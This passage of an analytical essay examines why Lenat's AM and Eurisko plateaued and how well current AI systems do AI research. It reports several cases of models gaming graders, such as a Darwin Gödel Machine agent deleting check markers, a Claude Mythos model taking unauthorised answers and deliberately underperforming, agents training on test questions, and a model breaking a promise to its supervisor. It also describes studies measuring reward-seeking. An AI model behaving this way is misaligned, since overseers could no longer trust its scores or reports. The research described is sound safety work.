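Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He eventually protected a small part of the code from changes by the rest of the program. This was a partial retreat from his original plan, because Eurisko could no longer improve the protected part.

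Another rule classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to delete them. This rule was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Neither rule seems to have caused Eurisko's plateau, since Lenat caught one and the other removed itself. But he checked the program's results regularly during much of this work. If Eurisko had run unattended for months, H59 might have done much more damage, and Lenat may have missed less obvious cases.

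Protecting the code stops a program from editing its own score, but the program can still exploit a weakness in the test, as Eurisko did with Traveller's damage rules. Modern systems have both problems. For example, one Darwin Gödel Machine agent improved its score by removing the markers that a check relied on.

### Proof checking and the 722 manuscripts

A proof checker is much harder to fool. In Lean, which many mathematicians use, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. Lean rejects the whole proof if a single step fails, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

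This makes a low hit rate much less of a problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so its hit rate was roughly 9%.

Suppose the model had written a proof for every problem, 372 of the proofs were correct, and OpenAI used a checker that accepted 5% of the wrong ones. The checker would have let through about 181 false proofs, so nearly a third of the accepted results would have been wrong. An exact checker would have rejected every false proof, and the failures would have wasted only a fairly small amount of computing time. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each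 result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

However, only about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves about 400 without it. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error less than 24 hours after the release, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes.

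We can infer little about the error rate among the unchecked manuscripts from three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%), because one day is far too short for mathematicians to read hundreds of difficult proofs.

Even with proof checking, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, since Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to decide which theorems are worth proving. OpenAI's model worked on problems that mathematicians had left open, so it did not have to make the kind of choice that AM made when it created a concept.

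### Are solved problems the right measure?

Some mathematicians think that even a correct proof of an important theorem can be the wrong goal. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the real goal is understanding, that solving problems is only a proxy for it, and that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark.

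The proxy probably worked well in the past because people usually had to develop new ideas to solve a famous problem, and other mathematicians could learn from those ideas. An AI system can produce the proof without anyone gaining that understanding. For example, a computer had checked OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before any human seemed to understand it.

A correct proof is still useful. Mathematicians can study it, simplify it and look for the main idea without worrying that they will find a fatal mistake. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who described its 722 manuscripts as "the beginning, not the completion". An AI system might also be able to build on a result that no person understands. The medalists' objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of how companies measure progress in mathematics than as a reason to expect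 AI mathematics to plateau.

### Models that follow the grader

Evaluators now also help shape the systems they judge. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or to work out what the grader rewards. The two look the same during training as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

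Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model could learn one trick for cheating a test without generally basing its behaviour on such beliefs.

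Their experiment had four steps:

1. They chose pairs of programming styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and company memos. In these, the grader preferred one style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the other.
3. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
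4. They gave both copies programming tasks and compared the styles they used.

Let *R* be the share of programs with single quotation marks. The basic measure is

gap = *R*(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − *R*(grader prefers double, users prefer single).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows users has a gap of −1. A model that ignores both has a gap of about 0. (For most comparisons the researchers used a logarithmic version, which works better for styles that are already very common or very rare.)

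The experiment needs an authority with an opposing preference. In early experiments, the researchers taught the model only one authority's preference, and the model sometimes assumed the others would agree. It could then follow the grader's style only because it thought users would like it too.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of an open model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. However, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks, which the researchers attributed to its training rather than to a flaw in the measure.

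They then tested four saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages favored the grader more, while results for conflicts between the other authorities changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

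| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look more trustworthy.

Højmark and colleagues also describe cases in which newer models exploited their tests. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious". H59 was much easier to catch because Lenat noticed its nearly perfect score.

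Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but could not. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the effect depends on how developers train a model, or perhaps on how capable the model is.

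#### Why would training favour reward-seeking?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader checks can help with every kind of test, unlike a trick that works on only one. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, reached the same hypothesis.

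A trait can spread even if the grader never rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a very small artificial model. The reward depended only on the quality of the model's actions, but the researchers made a separate trait correlate with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the available actions displayed the trait, it could not spread.

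The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, closely tracked these changes. In its simplest form, it is

change in the average trait = Cov(trait, relative success),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The equation does not distinguish traits that cause success from traits that merely accompany it.

Evaluator errors have longer-lasting effects in reinforcement learning than they had in the early programs. A misjudged concept in AM wasted some computing time and memory, but when a grader repeatedly rewards the wrong behaviour, that behaviour can become part of the model that generates all the later candidates.

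### Which research tasks are easiest to judge?

Some AI research tasks have excellent evaluators, and others have almost none. The table ranks five tasks from easiest to hardest to judge. The times are rough estimates.

| Task | How to judge a result | Time needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make existing code faster | Compare its speed and output with the old version | Seconds to hours | It fails on inputs that nobody tested |
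| Build a better coding agent | Score it on a benchmark | Hours to days | It exploits the benchmark or improves only on similar tasks |
| Find a better training method | Train small models with it and compare them | Days to weeks | The gain disappears in larger models |
| Choose a research direction | See what it leads to | Months to years | Nobody knows what the alternatives would have produced |
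| Make AI safe in the long run | Test models, study their internal workings and monitor their use | Years, and perhaps never conclusively | A model behaves well only while something is checking it |

At the top of the table, a system can tolerate thousands of failures because each test takes few resources and is fairly reliable. Further down, it gets fewer attempts and learns less from each one. For example, a research group can train many small models but very few at full size. Choosing a research direction raises the same problem Lenat saw in AM, because a direction's value is clear only in hindsight. If nothing else changed, a self-improving AI would probably improve fastest at the tasks near the top.

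Long-run safety is especially difficult because more testing, the usual response to an unreliable test, may not help. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model can do well on safety tests and still behave badly when oversight is weak or absent. Developers can train the model to avoid any bad behaviour they find, but it may learn only what graders reward in that situation.

This ranking can change because researchers can invent better evaluators. Højmark and colleagues did so when they turned a vague question about a model's motives into a gap they could measure. But a new test can stop working when models learn to recognise it. Højmark and colleagues taught the preferences through training documents partly because a capable model might recognise a simpler test that stated them in the prompt. In one example of the simpler test, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader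 and users as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

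## Did the programs lack knowledge and computing power?

Lenat eventually settled on another explanation, that AM and Eurisko had too little knowledge of the world. A program with no knowledge outside its own field can't borrow ideas from other fields, and it often can't detect that a line of work is obviously pointless. Lenat spent almost 40 years on a remedy, so this explanation has had a much larger practical test than the others. He also considered and rejected the idea that the programs simply needed more computing power.

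### Early signs in AM and Eurisko

Lenat had already raised the idea in his AM thesis, where he listed the convenient assumptions that made the program possible and admitted that they were all false. One was that AM's heuristics automatically included any common sense it would need. He thought even an AM with more heuristics than any human mathematician would not reach superhuman intelligence, because it would lack the life experiences that mathematicians draw on.

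Lenat tried to give AM a little of this experience through simulated experiments, which he later removed. They covered situations that small children learn from, such as seesaws and marbles in the pans of a balance. When he considered moving AM to a field like politics, he called the common-sense knowledge it would need "staggering", even for a very small topic.

Eurisko had the same problem. Lenat typed in 146 concepts for Traveller, which filled about 73 pages. A human beginner would also have to learn the rules, but would already know what a ship, a weapon and a battle are.

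However, Lenat also thought that Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped it win at Traveller. Other players designed fleets that would have made sense in a real war, while Eurisko had few built-in assumptions about fleets. The explanation that the programs lacked knowledge therefore fits Eurisko's disappointing results in mathematics better than its success in Traveller.

### "On the Thresholds of Knowledge"

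By 1987, Lenat was convinced that a lack of knowledge was the main limit. He made the case in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), written with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build DENDRAL, a program that worked out chemical structures. They argued that AM and Eurisko probably had enough methods but started with too few facts. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees.

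Their argument had three parts:

1. A program needs a lot of specific knowledge to do a difficult task well.
2. In an unfamiliar situation, it also needs general knowledge and analogies with distant subjects. An engineer with a strange circuit might think of water pipes and look for a leak. A program that knows only about skin diseases might decide that a rusty old car has measles.
3. Learning is itself a difficult task, so a program that knows little will learn slowly, while one that knows a lot will learn faster and faster.

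Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the rate of discovery as a curve that rises with the amount a program knows. They placed AM and Eurisko far to the left, where programs know little and the curve is almost flat.

Their best evidence came from DENDRAL. The table shows how many structures it had to consider for one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, as its builders added knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
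| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemical principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for NMR, a second kind of measurement | 1 |

DENDRAL is an impressive demonstration that knowledge can replace search. But the last and largest step also depended on new measurements of the compound, and chemists already knew the rules that DENDRAL needed. Nobody could have given AM similar rules for recognising valuable concepts that mathematicians had not yet thought of.

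Lenat and Feigenbaum reported no experiment in which AM or Eurisko received more general knowledge and made more discoveries. The closest is Lenat's geometry experiment with AM, which supports the idea that knowledge about the subject matters but doesn't show that AM needed to know about everyday life.

Dietterich thought that world knowledge was irrelevant because AM had succeeded without it. This is a good argument that such knowledge doesn't explain AM's success, but it is less convincing about the plateau, since a program could start well without general knowledge and still need it later.

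### What became of Cyc

Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 to supply the missing knowledge. The 1987 paper described a three-stage plan. People would first enter a large body of common sense by hand. The program would then learn more by reading, and finally do its own research to go beyond what humans knew.

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the first stage to take about ten years. They thought fewer than a million records like those in AM would cover most of what a person knows. One of their estimates came from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who assumed people store about four lasting memories an hour while growing up. Over 200,000 hours, that gives 800,000 memories.

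Cyc's staff entered facts that people rarely bother to state. Lenat (1995) gave the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By then Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements.

Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc*, gives much larger final figures.

| | Forecast in 1987 | Liu's figures |
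|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 years | 40 years |
| Work | 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
| Size | Under 1 million records | 30 million statements |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because one record can contain many statements. But the project took far more time and work than Lenat had expected.

Cyc did find some practical uses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in ordinary English, and the system was supposed to explain why it had chosen each patient. Searching and reasoning about existing records in this way is useful, but it is not automated discovery.

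According to Liu's account, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn by reading and by running scientific experiments on its own. He repeatedly said that a breakthrough was close, but it never came. Liu also notes that the company behind Cyc was secretive, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the system could do.

Lenat continued to defend the approach. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, he explained that formal logic lets a machine mechanically reach the same logical conclusions a person would from the same facts. That is valuable for answering questions, but a system can be very good at deduction and still never propose a new concept. AM's most important steps were not logical conclusions. For example, nothing in the definition of equality implies that someone should delete a condition and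 study collections of the same size.

Others thought Lenat had the right goal. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed that an AI system needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argued that researchers still had to get machines to reason about common sense, even if they did it without Cyc.

So Lenat may have been right about what AM and Eurisko lacked but wrong about how to provide it. A better test would have been to run Eurisko's heuristics with Cyc's knowledge and count the discoveries. There seems to be no published result from such a run.

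### Would more computing have helped?

The early programs ran on very little computing power by modern standards. Lenat used about 500 hours of processor time for the whole AM project and 1,300 hours for Eurisko's work on Traveller. Even so, he and Feigenbaum wrote that they had expected processor time to limit Eurisko but found that it was not the main limit.

Memory would not be a problem now. AM ended a typical run with about 300 concepts, each taking up about a thousand words of memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes could hold about two million concepts of that size.

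Speed is more complicated, because the number of possible concepts grows so quickly. Suppose AM had combined every ordered pair of its 115 starting concepts, as in Haase's calculation, then kept repeating this with all the concepts it had. Suppose also that each new definition took 18 seconds, about as long as each of AM's tasks.

| Round | New definitions | Time at AM's speed | Time if a million times faster |
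|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,225 | 66 hours | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 178 million | 100 years | 53 minutes |
| 3 | 32 million billion | 18 billion years | 18,000 years |

A computer a million times faster would make the second round easy, but the third would still be infeasible. AM used heuristics to avoid searching this blindly. These became less useful as it went on, though, and without good heuristics its search would have become more like this one.

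Lenat and Feigenbaum made the same point in general terms. If a program has *b* options at each step, it has to consider *b*ᵈ possibilities to look *d* steps ahead. With 100 options per step, a computer that can check a trillion possibilities can look 6 steps ahead, and one a million times faster can look 9 steps ahead. If the slower computer had enough knowledge to rule out 90 of the 100 options at each step, it could look 12 steps ahead.

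They made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess, where a large enough increase in speed might suffice. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion ten years later, largely through fast search.

AM's early discoveries may also have been a fixed set of results that brute-force search could reach. Dietterich predicted that such a search, using AM's operations, would take only polynomially more computing than AM's own search, not exponentially more. If so, more computing could have replaced AM's heuristics in reaching results such as multiplication. It would not have taken the program far beyond them, so Lenat was probably right that faster computers alone would not have prevented the plateau.

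### Knowledge learned from text

Lenat and Feigenbaum did not expect learning to provide the broad knowledge they wanted. They thought people would have to write the first part by hand, because a program needs common sense to understand what it reads. For example, it has to know the sizes of boxes and pens to work out that a box "in the pen" must be in an enclosure for animals. They dismissed several shortcuts that other researchers hoped for, including "If only our neural net were big enough".

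Language models proved them wrong about this by picking up common sense from their training text, without a first stage of hand-written facts. A model can learn a fact that no single sentence states. Lenat thought his peanut butter example was too obvious for anyone to publish, but a model can learn that people have to be awake to eat from thousands of stories in which they wake up and then have breakfast.

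This also makes it harder to separate knowledge from computing power. Lenat saw computing power mainly as a way to search faster, and for that purpose he had good reasons to prefer knowledge. He did not anticipate that enormous amounts of computing would become the best way to acquire the knowledge, so in that sense 1970s computers were a more serious limit than he thought.

### Does broad knowledge lead to new ideas?

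If a lack of knowledge was the main reason for the early plateaus, language models should be much better at producing a steady supply of new ideas. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University tested this in their 2024 study *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They collected proposals for research on language models from 49 human experts and from an AI system. Other experts rated the proposals without knowing their source. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ones averaged 4.84.

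But the system soon began to repeat itself. Si and colleagues had it generate 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were distinct. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, so generating more would have added little. This looks very much like a plateau, even though the model knew far more than AM or Eurisko.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers tested the ideas by having people carry them out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or AI idea. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the source of the idea.

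Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. Because there were only 43 projects, the larger drop is more reliable evidence than the final ranking. The drop suggests that reviewers of the original proposals had partly rewarded ideas for sounding new, before anyone knew whether they worked.

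In another 2025 study, *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents closely paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

These studies tested models from around 2024, and newer evidence is more favourable. When Huang and colleagues altered published scientific laws, GPT-6 recovered the new versions almost as often when no model could recall the original formula as when at least one could. Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in OpenAI's October 2026 proof. These results are hard to explain if language models can only repeat what they have read. But in both cases people had chosen the problem, while Si and colleagues asked the model to decide what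 was worth studying. Repeating their execution experiment with a current model would be very useful.

Recombining known ideas is not necessarily a weakness. Lenat's thesis quotes the writer Arthur Koestler, who thought that a creative act "uncovers, selects, re-shuffles, combines, synthesizes already existing facts". AM's definition of primes combined existing concepts in this way. It matters more whether the combinations are useful and whether the system can keep finding them.

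Lenat and Feigenbaum left open whether discovery would speed up or slow down once a program reached the limits of human knowledge. They expected that people would then have nothing left to teach it, so it would have to rely on its own discoveries. They wrote that only a program that had passed this point could show which would happen.

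## How much AI research can AI do now?

Lenat hoped that Eurisko would improve its own method of discovery. For an AI system today, the closest equivalent is AI research, because its results can go into the next system. In a typical project, researchers choose a question, design an experiment, write and run the code, interpret the results and decide what to do next. AI agents now write and run much of the code at the leading companies. They are less reliable at the other steps, especially when nobody has given them a score to improve.

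### Writing and running code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

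Agents are especially good at making existing code faster. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. The faster program must still pass every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, though the comparison doesn't show how much faster that researcher could make it in a week.

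Running experiments also involves a lot of troubleshooting. In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents used by the company's researchers were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This figure measures running time, not useful output. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

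Epoch AI used the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to estimate how much work each of 41 contributors produced per day. The share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch had no comparison group of engineers working without AI, so this is only suggestive evidence that AI caused the increase.

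### Research benchmarks

In a research benchmark, an agent works on a fixed task within a time limit, and usually a program scores the result. The table describes five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Human comparison | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site | Scores that won medals for human entrants | 24 hours |
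| RE-Bench | Solves seven research-engineering problems | Experts working on the same problems | 8 hours |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 published papers without the authors' code | Researchers reproducing some of the same papers | 12 hours |
| PostTrainBench | Trains a small language model to do well on a test | The version that the model's developer released | 10 hours on one GPU |
| AIRS-Bench | Tackles 20 problems from leading papers | The best published result | 24 hours on one GPU |

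MLE-bench is probably the least like research because, as *1GC-7RC* (2026) points out, many of its tasks are more about handling data than designing models. AIRS-Bench covers more of the research process. Its agents receive no starting code and have to come up with ideas, analyse experiments and refine their methods, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026).

In early tests, agents levelled off while people kept improving. In the first RE-Bench study, from 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours each, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours each, they scored twice as high as the agents. In PaperBench, from 2025, OpenAI's o1 model led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

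Newer agents can make good use of extra time if they have a way to test their work. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent has to write suitably difficult tasks for another model. When the researchers raised the time limit from 45 minutes to three hours, the average score of one agent, Kimi K3, rose from 0.184 to 0.541. It used the extra time to try its drafts on the other model and adjust them, because it couldn't work out their difficulty by reasoning alone.

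PostTrainBench comes closest to self-improvement because its agents train other language models. They start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that the best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for a single base model, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, not far below the official version's 44.8%.

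The models GPT-5.6 Sol trained outscored the official version at calling software tools, 93.5% to 84.0%, but trailed it on open-ended requests, 13.6% to 49.2%. The average also slightly favors the agent, which could train a separate model for each test, while a developer usually wants one model for everything. However, developers have far more time and computing power than the benchmark allows.

Some of the agents in the March study cheated by training their models on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own.

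Benchmarks also quickly become too easy. In CORE-Bench, agents use the code and data from published papers to reproduce the results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

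### Whole research projects

In April 2026, Anthropic described a project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, in which Claude agents designed every experiment. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

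This is an impressive result, even though the agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to improve. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Other developers have tested their systems by submitting AI-written papers to human reviewers. The best known is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2024. The first version proposed ideas, ran experiments using code templates prepared by people, and wrote up the results. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it in 2025, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and it presented well-known methods as new.

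The second version, from 2025, needs no templates. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) describes how the system searches a tree of possible experiments, continuing from the most promising one. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes it, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

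Zochi, a system from the company Intology, did better. In 2025, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Zochi for its main proceedings, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) considers such acceptances weak evidence. A developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

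Kirgis and colleagues therefore took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, additional computing credits and internet access. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

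The agents failed even though their initial directions closely resembled those of the human authors. They abandoned these directions after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that, though they used less than half of their Claude budgets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

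These agents plateaued for a different reason than AM, which had trouble finding good candidates. The agents had promising ideas but discarded them on poor evidence. Their weakest steps were interpreting results and deciding what to do next. More time probably wouldn't have helped much, since they didn't use all the time they had.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, they saw nearly all the same problems. But they had not yet tested Claude Fable 5, which was already available and more capable than Opus 4.8.

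Models show some signs of getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, a model about five months newer, the figure was 64%. This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

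There is the least evidence on how well AI can choose research questions, because people chose them in most of these tests. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to choose its own research questions.

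### Faster tasks and faster research

Speeding up some of the steps has a limited effect on the whole project. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes ten days, eight of them spent coding and running experiments. If AI makes that work ten times faster, it takes 0.8 days. The other two days don't change, so the project takes 2.8 days, and the overall speedup is 10/2.8, or about 3.6. Even if the coding and experiments took no time at all, the speedup would only be 5.

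The remaining work also becomes more important, because those two days make up 71% of the faster project. Doubling the speed of coding and experiments again would save 0.4 days, while doubling the speed of everything else would save a full day. Better judgement about which experiments to run could help even more by making some of them unnecessary.

This calculation assumes that researchers do the same project as before. In practice, they write more code and run more experiments because both have become easier. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated how much more useful work Anthropic's researchers were doing, given that they were adding eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, and the amount of other work they do has not changed, a standard economic model gives a factor of

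8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Kwa's central estimate was lower, about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the factor falls to around 2. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

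Research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity rises, because experiments also need computing power. Under one set of assumptions that Kwa considers, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

### METR's studies of developers

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so controlled experiments are valuable. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much.

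METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the original study and by 4% for new ones, but both estimates were consistent with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

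Other methods have produced higher estimates, but they also have problems. METR (2026) used records of work by seven of its technical staff to estimate that tasks they did with Claude Code would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The overall productivity gain was probably much smaller.

In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project.

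METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), compared two AI models, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for training a language model further. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

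This gain comes on top of whatever benefit Opus 4.6 provided, so the total effect of AI could be larger. However, the study was a pilot that covered a single task, and AI is unusually good at speeding up code. The gain might be smaller for choosing and interpreting experiments.

### Has progress at the laboratories sped up?

METR has also tried to measure progress at a whole company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In November 2026, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

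METR estimated that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

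METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important parts of the assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors.

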